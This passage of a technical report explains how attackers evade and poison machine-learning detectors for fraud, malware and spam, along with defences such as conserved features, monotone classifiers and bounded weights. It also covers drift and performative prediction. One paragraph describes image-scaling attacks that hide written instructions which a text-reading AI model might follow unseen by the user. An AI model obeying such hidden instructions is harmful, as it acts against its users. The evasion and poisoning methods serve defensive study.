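The last row matters to companies that can't run such an experiment. The researchers also surveyed people about how they would respond to hypothetical rewards, but the answers gave poor estimates of the costs. Across seven behaviours used in the rules, the survey costs varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the measured costs by a factor of about 100. Even so, the survey-based rule for income achieved about four fifths of the predicted improvement.

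Robustness can reduce accuracy much more if the manipulation an operator expects never happens. In a simulation that Björkegren and colleagues chose to show how standard methods fail, the standard rule had a squared error of 0.27 without manipulation and 3,961 with it. The robust rule had a squared error of 9.2 without manipulation and 1.9 with it.

The experiment probably understates what determined borrowers can do. Each task lasted a week, the average payout was about the size of a typical small digital loan, and participants had little chance to learn a rule from repeated attempts. Real borrowers have months and can learn from each other. The analysis also includes only weeks in which people accepted the task and uploaded their data, so it gives less weight to the least interested participants.

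### An attack has to work outside the table

A borrower who sends extra texts to improve a credit score still produces a valid phone record. Card thieves and malware authors are more limited in what they can change, because they need a particular payment to go through or program to run. A researcher who tests a detector by editing numbers in a table can easily create rows that no real payment or file could produce.

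The Fraud Detection Handbook's features include the number of payments on a card in the last seven days and their average amount. Suppose a stolen card has four payments averaging 50, and a thief wants a purchase of 600 to look ordinary. Someone editing the feature table could change the average to 200 directly. The thief can't rewrite the past payments, which are on the company's servers, and can only add new ones. Four more payments of 350 would raise the average to 200, but they would also double the count, and the detector would score each of them.

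Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call an attack realizable if it changes the object itself and keeps its malicious function. They contrast this with attacks on the features alone, which most defences assume. Such attacks usually search for features $x$ that minimise

$$f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - m_i)^2,$$

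where $f(x)$ is the detector's score, $m$ contains the features of the original malware and $\lambda$ is the price of each change.

The sum of squared changes to the features is a poor measure of how much a modification hinders the attacker. A malware author can insert thousands of instructions that do nothing, which changes the features a great deal with almost no effort. Deleting one tag that starts a script changes them very little, but it can break the malware.

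Tong and colleagues tested four detectors of malicious PDF files. SL2013 and Hidost examine a file's structure, including the kinds of object it contains and how they are linked. Two versions of PDFRate use its content and metadata, such as the author's name and counts of certain keywords. They trained the detectors on 5,586 malicious and 4,476 harmless files, then attacked them with EvadeML. This program inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF at random and keeps the most promising variants. It runs each variant in an isolated test system to check that it still behaves maliciously.

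They measured robustness as the share of 100 malicious files for which EvadeML failed to find a working variant that the detector missed. To harden a detector, they attacked it, added the successful variants to the training data and trained it again, repeating this until the attack stopped finding anything new or a set number of rounds had passed:

| Detector | No hardening | Hardened with attacks on features | The same, conserved features fixed | Hardened with EvadeML |
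|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical features | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After hardening against simulated changes to the features, the structure-based detectors were still vulnerable to about a third of the real attacks, but the same approach was enough for PDFRate. An operator can't tell in advance which result to expect, so a detector that resists simulated changes still needs testing with working malicious files.

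### Features the attacker has to keep

The third column of the table uses conserved features, which an attacker can't change alone without losing the malicious function. In a PDF that attacks through a script, the object that starts the script is one of them. Tong and colleagues added the condition that the simulated attacker must leave these features alone,

$$x_i = m_i \quad \text{for every conserved feature } i,$$

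and repeated the hardening. The simulated attacks then resembled real ones more closely, and SL2013's robustness rose from 62% to 87%. Only eight of its 6,087 features were conserved.

Ordinary statistical methods don't identify conserved features, the ones malware needs in order to work. When a standard method reduced SL2013 to its eight most useful features, only three of them were conserved. Many strong signs of malware, such as a missing author name, result from the malware writer's laziness and are easy to fix. Conserved features can be weak signs because harmless files need them too. Finding them requires changing real files and checking whether the malware still works.

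A detector built from the conserved features alone resisted every EvadeML attack, but when set to flag 4% of harmless files, it still missed 11% of ordinary malware. A rule that only checked for JavaScript missed 14% at the same false alarm rate. With either one, a company that scans a million harmless files a day would get 40,000 false alarms daily.

Attackers can also hide a feature from the detector without losing the function it indicates. The PDF format allows the same name to be written in more than one way. When Tong and colleagues rewrote the names of important tags in another notation, PDF readers still processed them correctly, but the program that computed PDFRate's features did not. The detector based only on conserved features then detected none of the altered files. A conserved feature therefore protects the detector only if the software reliably recognises the script that the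 attacker must keep.

The hardened detector that used all its features, with the conserved ones fixed during training, still resisted this attack in 98% of cases. It was also more robust than detectors hardened with EvadeML. Training against one powerful attack can leave a detector vulnerable to another. Against MalGAN, which only adds features, the robustness of the EvadeML-hardened detectors fell to 0% in most cases, while that of detectors with fixed conserved features stayed at 100%. The researchers did not turn the MalGAN examples into actual PDF files.

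Payment data has no feature quite as hard for an attacker to change as the script in a PDF. The closest is the delivery address, since the goods must reach someone who works with the thief. A detector can use this address, but the thief can hire a go-between or redirect the parcel after checkout. These steps cost money and leave traces, so the address still makes manipulation harder even though it isn't strictly conserved.

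### When no learner can help

Some attacks succeed because the classifier's decision boundary is in the wrong place, which better training can fix. Others succeed because they give a malicious file exactly the same feature values as harmless ones, so every classifier that uses only those features must treat them alike.

Let $P$ be the distribution of features among harmless cases and $Q$ their distribution among attacks after manipulation. For any rule that flags a set of feature values $A$,

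$$Q(A) - P(A) \le \max_{B}\,|Q(B) - P(B)|.$$

The left side is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. The right side is the largest difference any model could achieve, and it is zero when the two distributions are equal. Every model then has an AUC of 0.5. If the right side is 0.2 and the operator accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless cases, no model can catch more than 21% of the attacks.

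Maiorca and colleagues studied malware in Adobe Flash files, a format once common for web animations. They found that retraining a detector on manipulated malware may not be enough, because the manipulated files can have features indistinguishable from those of harmless ones. The detector then needs different features, such as a record of what the file does when it runs.

The payment company can use the same test. If a thief with a fresh device, an old account and a matching address has the same feature values as a genuine customer, a larger model or more training data won't help tell them apart. The company has to obtain new information, for instance by sending a code to the cardholder's phone. That stops some thieves, but it also annoys customers and loses some sales.

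### Scores that added content can't lower

Adding harmless material to a malicious file is often the easiest manipulation, because the malicious code doesn't have to change. In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber used this method against Cylance's commercial antivirus product, which relied on machine learning. They studied the product's model and found a strong bias towards rating files as safe if they resembled a certain video game. When they appended text from the game to known malware, the product accepted many of the files, although the malware still worked. Cylance confirmed the weakness and changed its product.

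A monotone classifier blocks this kind of attack. Its score can rise but never fall when a feature increases:

$$x_i \le x'_i \;\text{ for all } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad f(x) \le f(x').$$

If every feature counts something in the file, appending content can only raise the counts. It therefore can't lower the score of a model whose score never falls when a count rises. A linear model meets this condition if none of its weights is negative.

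Suppose a detector adds 3 points for each suspicious system call, subtracts 0.02 for each ordinary piece of text, and flags files that score above 5. Malware with three such calls and 100 pieces of text scores 7. If its author appends 150 more pieces, it scores 4 and escapes detection. Without the negative weight, the malware would score 9 no matter how much text its author added.

The monotone detector raises more false alarms. A legitimate backup program might make the same three system calls and contain 400 pieces of text. The old detector would give it a score of 1, but the monotone one would give it 9. Any monotone classifier that flags a malicious file must also flag every harmless file whose counts are all at least as high. If the operator raises the threshold enough to let the backup program through, the malware gets through too.

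Monotonicity also does not protect against removing or disguising content, as in the attack that rewrote the PDF tags. Its protection against added content depends on the features. If a score rises with the share of calls that are suspicious, an attacker can lower it by adding ordinary calls.

### Keeping the model secret

An adversary who doesn't know a classifier's rule has to guess which features to change. In Kenya, the 23% loss when the standard rules were disclosed is an estimate of how much secrecy helped them over a few weeks. But Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy fragile, because information about a classifier can leak and outsiders can infer much about it from its decisions. Some laws also require operators to explain automated decisions to the people affected.

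Companies often combine secrecy with regular retraining, but each new model is still trained on past behaviour. In Björkegren and colleagues' simulation, a model trained only on the latest responses kept switching between two bad rules.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a leak of this kind. The email security company Proofpoint attached its spam model's scores to the headers of scanned messages. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent many emails, collected the scores and trained a copy of the model, which they used to design messages that got past the original.

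Eykholt and colleagues still consider secrecy useful, because most attacks need many queries and a defender can watch for them. In their tests on an image classifier, an attacker who knew the model needed about 7 queries on average, and one who saw only its outputs needed about 63. Training the classifier to resist attacks raised these numbers to 21 and 72. Sixty-three queries would be a lot for a thief who risks a stolen card on each one, but not for someone who can run them on a copy of an antivirus program at home.

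Successive attack queries also resemble each other, so a monitor can detect an attack by comparing queries. When a monitor compared each query with the last 50, only 7 of 100 attacks by someone who knew the hardened classifier succeeded before it raised an alarm. When the attacker inserted 35 rounds of harmless queries between the attack rounds, 25 succeeded. Eykholt and colleagues report that the attacker almost always succeeded with longer gaps.

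An attacker can also spread the queries over many accounts. A thief with a hundred stolen cards, for example, already appears in the system as a hundred customers. To detect the queries, the payment company would have to compare attempts across all its cards, which is difficult because many genuine purchases also look alike.

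## How feature selection and preprocessing can help an attacker

Removing features can make a detector easier to evade. Suppose a fraud detector adds up the weights of the warning signs in a payment and raises an alarm at a score of 4 or more. One version uses ten signs with a weight of 1 each. A payment with all ten scores 10, and the thief must remove seven of them to escape. Another version uses three signs, with weights 4, 3 and 3. A payment with all three also scores 10, but the thief can escape by removing two signs, as long as one is the sign with weight 4.

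Both versions may detect stored frauds equally well, and an engineer would then prefer the smaller one because it takes less computing power and is easier to explain. But the weights of the features matter as well as their number. If one of ten signs has a weight of 5.5 and the other nine have 0.5 each, the thief needs to remove only three.

*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) cites several earlier studies that found in practice that using fewer features can make a classifier easier to evade. For example, a spam filter with a smaller dictionary can be just as accurate on ordinary mail but much less accurate once spammers start changing words.

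### Substitutes for a dropped feature

Dropping a feature does the most damage when the attacker can replace a behavior that the detector still checks with the one the feature measured. Suppose the payment company's detector treats purchases of gift cards and prepaid phone credit as warning signs. An engineer drops the phone credit feature because few past frauds involved such purchases. A thief can resell either, so he can avoid the remaining warning sign by buying phone credit instead of gift cards.

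Li and Vorobeychik, in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, a 2014 conference paper, call this cross-substitution. Most earlier models of evasion measured the attacker's cost by how far the changed message $x'$ is from the message $x$ that the attacker would have liked to send:

$$c(x', x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x'_i - x_i|,$$

where $a_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ to the attacker. Under this formula, replacing "money" with "cash" costs as much as deleting one word and adding an unrelated one. Li and Vorobeychik instead put interchangeable words in a class, and a swap within a class adds nothing to the cost. A class can contain synonyms or misspellings that differ by a letter or two.

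Researchers tested the effect of feature selection using two collections of email and one of internet advertisements. In the largest, the Enron emails, they ranked 3,000 words by how much their frequency differed between spam and genuine mail, then trained four kinds of classifier on different numbers of top-ranked words, from 5 to 1,000. A simulated spammer then searched for the lowest-cost version of each message that would get past the classifier. The spammer could try only a limited number of versions, and sent the original if every successful version cost too much.

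Without the spammer, the error usually stopped falling beyond a certain number of words, and an engineer would normally choose a number near that point. The best number tended to be larger when the spammer was present. Swaps raised the error further, especially when the classes of interchangeable words were larger. The model may penalize swaps too little, since a real reader might distrust an offer full of misspellings.

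One proposed remedy replaces each class of interchangeable words with a single feature that is present if any word in the class is present, so changing "money" to "cash" doesn't change the score. On the Enron emails, this simple method often beat two existing methods designed for adversarial settings, but it did relatively poorly on the other email collection. It also works only for substitutes the engineer has thought of.

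The second remedy trains a linear classifier on spam as the spammer would rewrite it:

$$\min_w\; \alpha\!\!\sum_{j\ \text{genuine}}\!\! \ell(-w^{\top}x_j) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\!\!\sum_{j\ \text{spam}}\!\! \ell\big(w^{\top}F(x_j; w)\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_i |w_i| .$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for errors, $\alpha$ balances false alarms against missed spam, and $F(x_j; w)$ is the message the spammer would send against a classifier with weights $w$. The last term pushes weights to zero, so a word stays in the model only if it reduces the other two terms enough. This method had the lowest error in every case Li and Vorobeychik evaluated. When they let the spammer try more versions of each message, the method kept more words.

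### A dispute about how to measure the attack

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, claim to "empirically disprove" the idea that feature selection weakens security. They object to comparing models with different numbers of features by the total change an attacker must make, as they say Zhang and colleagues did. In their view, the fair measure is the change relative to the number of features.

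They used logistic regression with LASSO, a method that selects features during training by adding the penalty $\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$ to the training error. A larger $\lambda$ sets more weights to zero. They trained models on images of handwritten sevens and nines, on the system calls of ransomware and ordinary programs, and on keyword counts from PDF files. They then looked for the smallest change that made each model err, and measured it in three ways:

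- L1 is the sum of the changes to all features.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single feature.

If each of $f$ features ranges from 0 to 1, the largest possible distance is $f$ for L1, $\sqrt f$ for L2 and 1 for L∞. Bao and colleagues divided each measured distance by this maximum.

An invented example shows how much depends on the measure. Suppose an attacker has to lower the score by 6 and can change every feature by up to 1 in the helpful direction. One model has 784 features of weight 0.1 and the other has ten of weight 1:

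| What the attacker must do | 784 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Change some features completely | 60 features | 6 features |
| The same, as a share of all features | 7.7% | 60% |
| Change every feature by the same small amount | 0.077 each | 0.6 each |

The large model is ten times as hard to evade if the attacker pays for each feature changed, and about eight times as easy if the attacker can change everything slightly. Bao and colleagues found a similar reversal in the images when they compared the full model of 784 pixels with one of only ten:

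| Measure | Total change | Change relative to the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Full model needs 3 times as much | Small model needs 4 times as much |
| L2 | Small model needs somewhat less | Small model needs 7 times as much |
| L∞ | Small model needs 10 times as much | The same |

The two L1 figures are inconsistent. If the full model needs three times the total change, dividing its total by 784 and the small model's by 10 should make the small model's figure about 26 times the full model's, not four times. The direction of the result is the same either way.

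These results are consistent with the earlier finding, because the full model did need a larger total change under L1. The right measure depends on what makes a change difficult for the attacker. Someone who alters a photograph wants the change to be invisible, so a faint change to every pixel may be acceptable, and L∞ is a reasonable measure. A spammer who has to replace six words does the same work whether the filter checks ten words or 784. For the payment company, the money and effort an attacker needs for each change are a better guide than any of these distances.

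Bao and colleagues offer another argument for the relative measure. The altered examples differed more from genuine ones when the model had fewer features, so a monitor that checks for unusual inputs would be more likely to detect them. This helps only if the company runs one. The smaller models were also less accurate. On the images, the model with ten pixels was about 4.5% less accurate than the full model, and the one with 100 pixels was about 1.5% less accurate.

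They also assume that the features LASSO removes are of little use to the attacker, but cross-substitution contradicts this. They acknowledge that a spammer can write "prof1t" to evade a filter that checks for "profit", but treat this as a flaw in how the designers represented the data, not in feature selection, though an engineer has to deal with it either way.

### Choosing features with evasion in mind

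Zhang and colleagues make the attacker's cost part of the selection itself. Let $\theta$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks which features the model uses. They choose $m$ features by solving

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; G(\theta) + \lambda\,S(\theta), \qquad \sum_k \theta_k = m,$$

where $G$ is the classifier's accuracy without attacks and $S$ is its evasion cost, the average number of changes a malicious example needs to get through. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy the engineer will give up for security.

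The program can use forward selection, adding one feature at a time. For each candidate, it measures the accuracy as usual and also simulates attacks on the malicious examples. It divides the evasion costs by the largest one among the candidates so that they don't exceed 1. Suppose adding one word gives an accuracy of 98.5% and an evasion cost of six words, while another gives 98.0% and nine words. With $\lambda = 0.5$, their scores are

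$$0.985 + 0.5\cdot\tfrac{6}{9} \approx 1.32 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.980 + 0.5\cdot\tfrac{9}{9} = 1.48,$$

so the program adds the second word. Ordinary selection by accuracy would have added the first.

Zhang and colleagues tested their feature selection method on a public collection of about 75,000 emails. They first cut the features from more than 20,000 words to 500, then compared their method with ordinary selection at equal numbers of words. Their experiments therefore show that an engineer can choose a given number of features more safely, but they don't measure how much security the engineer loses by using fewer.

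Without attacks, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. When the spammer changed words, the filter built with their method always caught significantly more spam at a false-alarm rate of 1%, whether the spammer knew the filter or had only a copy trained on 500 other emails. Still, even a spammer with only the copy could get past the filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

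In a second test, on PDF malware, the simulated attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing an object can break the file. The results varied more. Few of the improvements were statistically significant against an attacker who knew the detector. When the attacker had only a copy of it, the method was significantly better with 23, 46 or 68 of the 114 keywords, once the attacker could add more than three keywords.

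The method had mainly chosen keywords that were more common in malware. An attacker who can only add keywords can't lower those counts, so imitating a harmless file becomes harder. Zhang and colleagues suggest using this preference as a quick rule for selecting features without simulating attacks. For malware detection, Bao and colleagues similarly propose removing only features that indicate harmless behaviour. Like monotone classifiers, both ideas protect only against added content.

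Simulating the attacks takes a lot of computing. Choosing 100 words out of 500 with five-fold cross-validation means training about 225,000 classifiers, before any tuning. Ordinary selection by accuracy needs that many too, but the new method also requires simulating attacks on each one. A company that selects its features once a year may accept this, but one that selects them every night probably can't.

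### Spreading the weight over many features

An engineer can also leave the features alone and stop the model from relying too much on any of them. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, did this for DREBIN, the Android malware detector. Each of its features is either present or absent in an app, so if an attacker changes $K$ of them, the score can fall by at most

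$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |w_{(k)}| \;\le\; K \max_j |w_j| ,$$

where $|w_{(1)}|, |w_{(2)}|, \dots$ are the sizes of the weights from largest to smallest. Limiting the largest weight therefore limits what each change can achieve. Demontis and colleagues trained the same kind of linear model as DREBIN but required every weight to stay between a lower and an upper bound:

$$w^{\text{lb}}_k \le w_k \le w^{\text{ub}}_k \quad \text{for every feature } k .$$

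Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 harmless apps and 5,615 malicious ones. The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in the one with bounded weights. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an attacker who knew all the weights could cut the ordinary detector's detection rate to 60% by changing two features per app, but had to change 15 to do the same to the bounded detector. The researchers describe the improvement as about tenfold, though 15 divided by 2 is 7.5. Without an attack, the bounded detector caught only slightly less malware than the best of the models they compared.

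Another version used only features from the app's manifest, a file that declares the permissions and components the app needs. An attacker can't easily remove these features. This version performed significantly worse on unmodified malware, as did the PDF detector built only from conserved features.

Demontis and colleagues point out a direct trade-off between security and a short list of features, because a detector with even weights relies on many features that may be redundant. Yet their own detector used only 10,000 of more than a million features, chosen because their frequency differed most between malware and harmless apps. They counted changes only among those 10,000, so the result doesn't show what a malware author could do by switching to one of the dropped features.

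Even weights alone don't make a detector hard to evade. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers and compared their evasion cost with an older index of evenness,

$$E = \frac{2}{d-1}\left[d - \sum_{k=1}^{d} \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}|w_{(i)}|}{\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|}\right],$$

which is 1 when all $d$ weights have the same size and 0 when a single feature has all the weight. The correlation was almost zero. The two fraud detectors at the start of this section make this result less surprising. The one with ten equal weights has $E = 1$ and the one with weights 4, 3 and 3 has $E = 0.9$, although evading the first takes seven changes and evading the second takes two.

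The index also does not account for which features an attack has. A payment with five of the ten equal warning signs scores 5, and the thief avoids detection by removing two. Demontis and colleagues had better evidence for their conclusion because they simulated attacks on real malware and counted the changes. An engineer who limits the weights should run similar simulations before relying on the result.

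### Poisoning the choice of features

So far the attacker has changed only inputs to a finished detector. An attacker who can add examples to the training data can also influence which features the detector uses. For example, spam filters learn from messages that users label, and a spammer can open an account and label messages too.

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, attacked three methods that choose features while fitting a linear model. Besides the training error, each method minimises a penalty on the weights:

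| Method | Penalty | Effect on the features |
|---|---|---|
| LASSO | $\sum_i \lvert w_i\rvert$ | Sets many weights to exactly zero |
| Ridge regression | $\tfrac12\sum_i w_i^2$ | Shrinks the weights but keeps nearly all features |
| Elastic net | Half of each | In between |

The models were trained on 300 PDF files, each described by 114 keyword counts, and tested on 5,000 others. The simulated attacker added files with known labels to the training data and repeatedly adjusted their keyword counts so that the retrained model would make larger errors on clean data.

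Adding 75 poisoned files to the 300 training files, so that 20% of the training set was poisoned, raised LASSO's error from 2% to 20%. The error of the other two methods rose slightly less. The attacker did about as well with 300 similar files of its own as with the real training data, so keeping the training data secret would have helped little. Copying random files and mislabeling them did far less damage.

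The choice of features changed well before the error reached its peak. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues took the $k$ features with the largest weights before and after the attack, counted the $r$ features that were in both lists, and corrected for chance:

$$I = \frac{r\,d - k^2}{k\,(d-k)} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of available features. Two random lists of 30 keywords out of 114 share about eight on average, which gives an index near 0. Sharing 20 gives 0.55, and identical lists give 1. With less than 5% of the training set poisoned (fewer than 16 added files), LASSO's choice was almost random by this measure. Ridge regression was more stable, perhaps because it spreads its weight over more features.

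The experiment supports a weaker claim than Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can almost arbitrarily control feature selection. An index near 0 means that the attack destroyed the original selection, but an attacker who wants to evade the detector later needs the selection to include particular features that are easy to change. Xiao and colleagues describe such an attack but didn't carry it out. LASSO can also switch between closely related keywords without losing much accuracy, so a large change in the list doesn't always mean a much worse detector.

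The small training set made the attack easier. In the Fraud Detection Handbook's example, which has 67,240 simulated payments, an attacker would have to add more than 3,500 to control 5% of the resulting data. Small datasets with many features therefore carry two risks, because selecting features before the split also inflates the test score most on such data. Regular retraining gives the attacker more opportunities to add examples.

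Xiao and colleagues tested no defence, but they capped every keyword count at 20, because an attacker who could repeat a keyword without limit could influence the training arbitrarily. An engineer can take the same precaution, and can also run the selection separately on data from different sources or months and examine any feature chosen in only one run. This comparison doesn't help if the attacker has poisoned all the sources or months equally.

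### Images that change when the software resizes them

Preprocessing can help an attacker in a different way, because the model may receive a different input from the one a person checks. Most image models accept only small pictures of a fixed size, so the software shrinks whatever a user uploads. Suppose it reduces a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 100 by 100. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block of 10 by 10 and ignores the other 99. An attacker who controls that 1% of the pixels therefore determines the entire picture that the model receives, while a person looking at the original sees mainly the other 99%.

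Security researchers described this attack in papers from 2019 and 2020, and the security firm Trail of Bits reported in August 2025 that it also worked on deployed AI systems. The danger is greater when the model can read text and use other software, because the hidden picture may contain written instructions that the user never sees but the model might follow.

The same trick can poison training data. A reviewer looks at the full-size photograph and confirms its label, but the model trains on a different picture with that label. Rechecking the label against the original photograph won't reveal the problem.

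The remedy is to compute the small picture from every pixel of the large one. If the software averages each block of 100 pixels, turning one pixel from white to black lowers the block's brightness by only 1%. The attacker then has to change most of the large picture to change the small one substantially, and a person would notice. Two common methods, bilinear and bicubic scaling, may not provide this protection, because some programs use only the nearest 4 or 16 pixels even when they shrink an image greatly.

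The company can also show reviewers and users the picture the model receives, which helps with any resizing method. Or it can accept only images that are already the right size, which removes the resizing step but inconveniences users.

### Files that two programs read differently

A detector works on features that a program called a parser extracts from a file. Another program later opens the file and acts on it. If the two programs interpret the file differently, the detector may approve something other than what the user or the bank receives. Tong and colleagues exploited such a difference by rewriting the tags in malicious PDFs.

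Payment data can have the same problem. Suppose a message from a shop contains the amount twice, first as 20 and then as 600. The fraud detector's parser keeps the first value and the bank's keeps the last, so the detector scores a payment of 20 and the bank transfers 600. Retraining can't fix this, because the model never receives the amount the bank transfers.

The safest design parses each message once and passes the result to both the detector and the payment system. Where that isn't possible, the company can reject any message that breaks the format's rules or that its two parsers interpret differently. Strict rules will also block some honest senders with old or badly written software.

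The Android malware detector DREBIN examines an app without running it, so it also extracts features from code that the phone never executes. A malware author can add harmless-looking features in such code without affecting what the app does. Demontis and colleagues suggest examining only code that the app can reach. An attacker would then have to change working code, which is harder to do without breaking the app.

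A malware author can also encrypt parts of the code so that the phone can read them when the app runs but the detector can't beforehand. Demontis and colleagues tried seven combinations of disguises from a commercial tool that developers use to protect their apps. The detectors still caught at least 90% of the malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%, partly because the manifest remained readable. But the tool wasn't designed to defeat detectors, and programs that hide all of an app's code until it runs might evade this kind of analysis entirely.

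### Blanks that a user can choose to leave

Many forms have optional fields, and the software has to fill in the blanks. Sharma's benchmark showed that using the median of all rows does almost no harm through leakage. But this method assumes that a blank reveals nothing about the missing value, which isn't true when people can choose what to leave out.

Suppose the checkout page has an optional field for a phone number. The payment company looks up each number, gives it a risk rating between 0 and 1, and adds three times the rating to the fraud score. A thief's number has a rating of 0.9, which would add 2.7. The median rating is 0.1, so leaving the field blank adds only 0.3. In general, a user with value $x$ does better by leaving a blank whenever

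$$s(\text{fill-in value}) < s(x),$$

where $s$ is the fraud score with everything else unchanged. The thief doesn't have to falsify anything or know how the model works. Trying a payment with and without the number may be enough.

A common improvement is to give the model an extra feature that records whether the field was blank. The model can then learn how risky blanks are. If 1,000 past payments had no number and 20 of them were fraudulent, it will estimate the risk of a blank at about 2%. Once 200 more thieves leave the field blank, 220 of 1,200 such payments are fraudulent, or about 18%, and the old estimate is far too low. Retraining corrects the estimate but also makes the 980 honest customers who prefer not to give their number look suspicious.

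If the company scores a blank as badly as the worst answer, nobody gains by leaving the field empty, but honest customers who prefer not to answer are penalized too. For an important field, the company can make an answer compulsory or get the information from a source the customer doesn't control, such as the card issuer. It can also leave the field optional and ask for it only when the payment's other details put the score close to the threshold, so that most honest customers never have to provide it.

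## How changing feature distributions degrade a deployed model

A deployed fraud detector's formula stays the same until the company retrains it, but the payments it checks change. Thieves may learn to leave the phone number field blank, for instance. Payments also change for innocent reasons, such as a holiday season or a new group of shops, and some of these changes don't make the detector less accurate.

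### Three kinds of drift

Let $x$ be a payment's features and $y$ its label. One can split their joint distribution in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

The kinds of drift differ in which of these parts changes:

- **Covariate shift:** $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. The payment company signs up furniture shops, so many more payments exceed 1,000, but a payment with given features is as likely to be fraudulent as before.
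- **Label shift:** $P(y)$ changes and $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. A large batch of stolen card numbers goes on sale and the fraud rate doubles, but frauds still look like earlier frauds and genuine payments like earlier genuine ones.
- **Concept drift:** $P(y \mid x)$ changes. A blank phone field used to mean a 2% risk of fraud and now means 18%.

Covariate shift can harm a model only if the model scores some possible payments incorrectly. A model whose training data included only a handful of payments above 1,000 has little basis for scoring payments that large.

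Label shift also changes $P(y \mid x)$, because any given payment becomes more likely to be a fraud. Engineers treat it separately because they can correct it with arithmetic. If the fraud rate goes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the odds of fraud for every payment change by the same factor,

$$\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, so a payment with a 30% risk now has a risk of 46%. The order of the payments stays the same, and so does the AUC. The company only has to adjust its scores or its threshold. Concept drift can change the order, and no such formula corrects it.

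### Training-serving skew

Training-serving skew occurs when the live system computes a feature differently from the training code, even though the payments haven't changed. Almeida, writing for the digital bank Nubank, explains that companies train real-time models in one software environment and run them in another, and that different people usually handle training and deployment.

Suppose a fraud detector uses the number of payments on a card in the last 24 hours as a feature. The training code counts only approved payments, but the live service, written by another team, also counts declined attempts. A customer who mistypes her security code three times before getting it right would have a count of 0 under the training code, but has a count of 3 at checkout. The detector then treats her like a thief making repeated payments on a stolen card.

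Google calls this feature skew and distinguishes it from schema skew, in which training and live data have different formats. Zinkevich, in *Rules of Machine Learning*, uses "training-serving skew" more broadly to include changes in the data themselves, which this report calls drift. He recommends logging the feature values the live system uses and training on that log. This removes the difference between training and live values, but a new feature has no logged history, so the team has to collect data for a while before using it.

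### Finding the cause of a drop after launch

Suppose the detector had an AUC of 0.95 in testing but reaches only 0.85 on live payments. Leakage, skew and drift can each cause this drop, and they need different repairs. The timing of the drop can help distinguish them. A drop caused by leakage appears in full on the first day, while one caused by skew begins at launch or with a later software update. Drift usually grows over time, but it also causes a drop on the first day if the company launches the model six months after the training data ended.

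Comparing feature values gives better evidence. For a sample of live payments, the engineer compares the values in the live log with those the training code computes from a copy of the database saved at the time of payment, and with those it computes from the database a month later. She also repeats the original test with all the safeguards against leakage in place.

| Cause | Live log against training code run at the time | Training code run a month later | Repeated original test |
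|---|---|---|---|
| A feature that someone fills in later | Same | Different | Score falls |
| A leaky test, such as one with copied rows | Same | Same | Score falls |
| Skew | Different | No further change | Score stays high |
| Drift | Same | Same | Score stays high |

She can confirm drift by training a new model on recent payments and testing it on later ones. If the score recovers, the old model was out of date. If it doesn't, drift is still possible, because the available features may no longer separate thieves from customers as well. If several causes occur together, she has to fix one and measure again.

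### When the model changes its own data

A bank that predicts a default may charge the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce predictions that influence their own outcomes. The paper writes $D(\theta)$ for the distribution of cases that arises when the bank uses a model with parameters $\theta$. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction, but the applicant in the bank example doesn't have to manipulate anything.

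A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{(x,y)\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\big[\ell(x, y;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for an error. Retraining a stable model on new data returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, which one can also read as a loan. Strong applicants have $x = 1$ and weak ones $x = -1$. The bank predicts that an applicant will repay with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + 0.2x + 0.2\,\theta x$. The last term is the effect of the interest rate that the bank sets according to its prediction. Each retraining then gives

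$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.2 + 0.2\,\theta_t .$$

Starting from 0, the bank gets 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, and soon settles at 0.25. It now correctly predicts that 75% of strong applicants and 25% of weak ones will repay.

A stable model can have a larger error than an unstable one. In this example, the mean squared error is 0.188 at the stable point but 0.183 at $\theta = \tfrac13$, even though the bank then predicts that 83% of strong applicants will repay and only 77% do. More extreme predictions make outcomes more predictable, partly because higher interest rates push more weak applicants into default.

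Whether retraining reaches a stable point depends on how strongly the data respond to the model. Let $\varepsilon$ be the most that the distribution can move for each unit of change in the parameters. Let $\gamma$ be the minimum curvature of the penalty, and let $\beta$ limit how fast its slope can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta},$$

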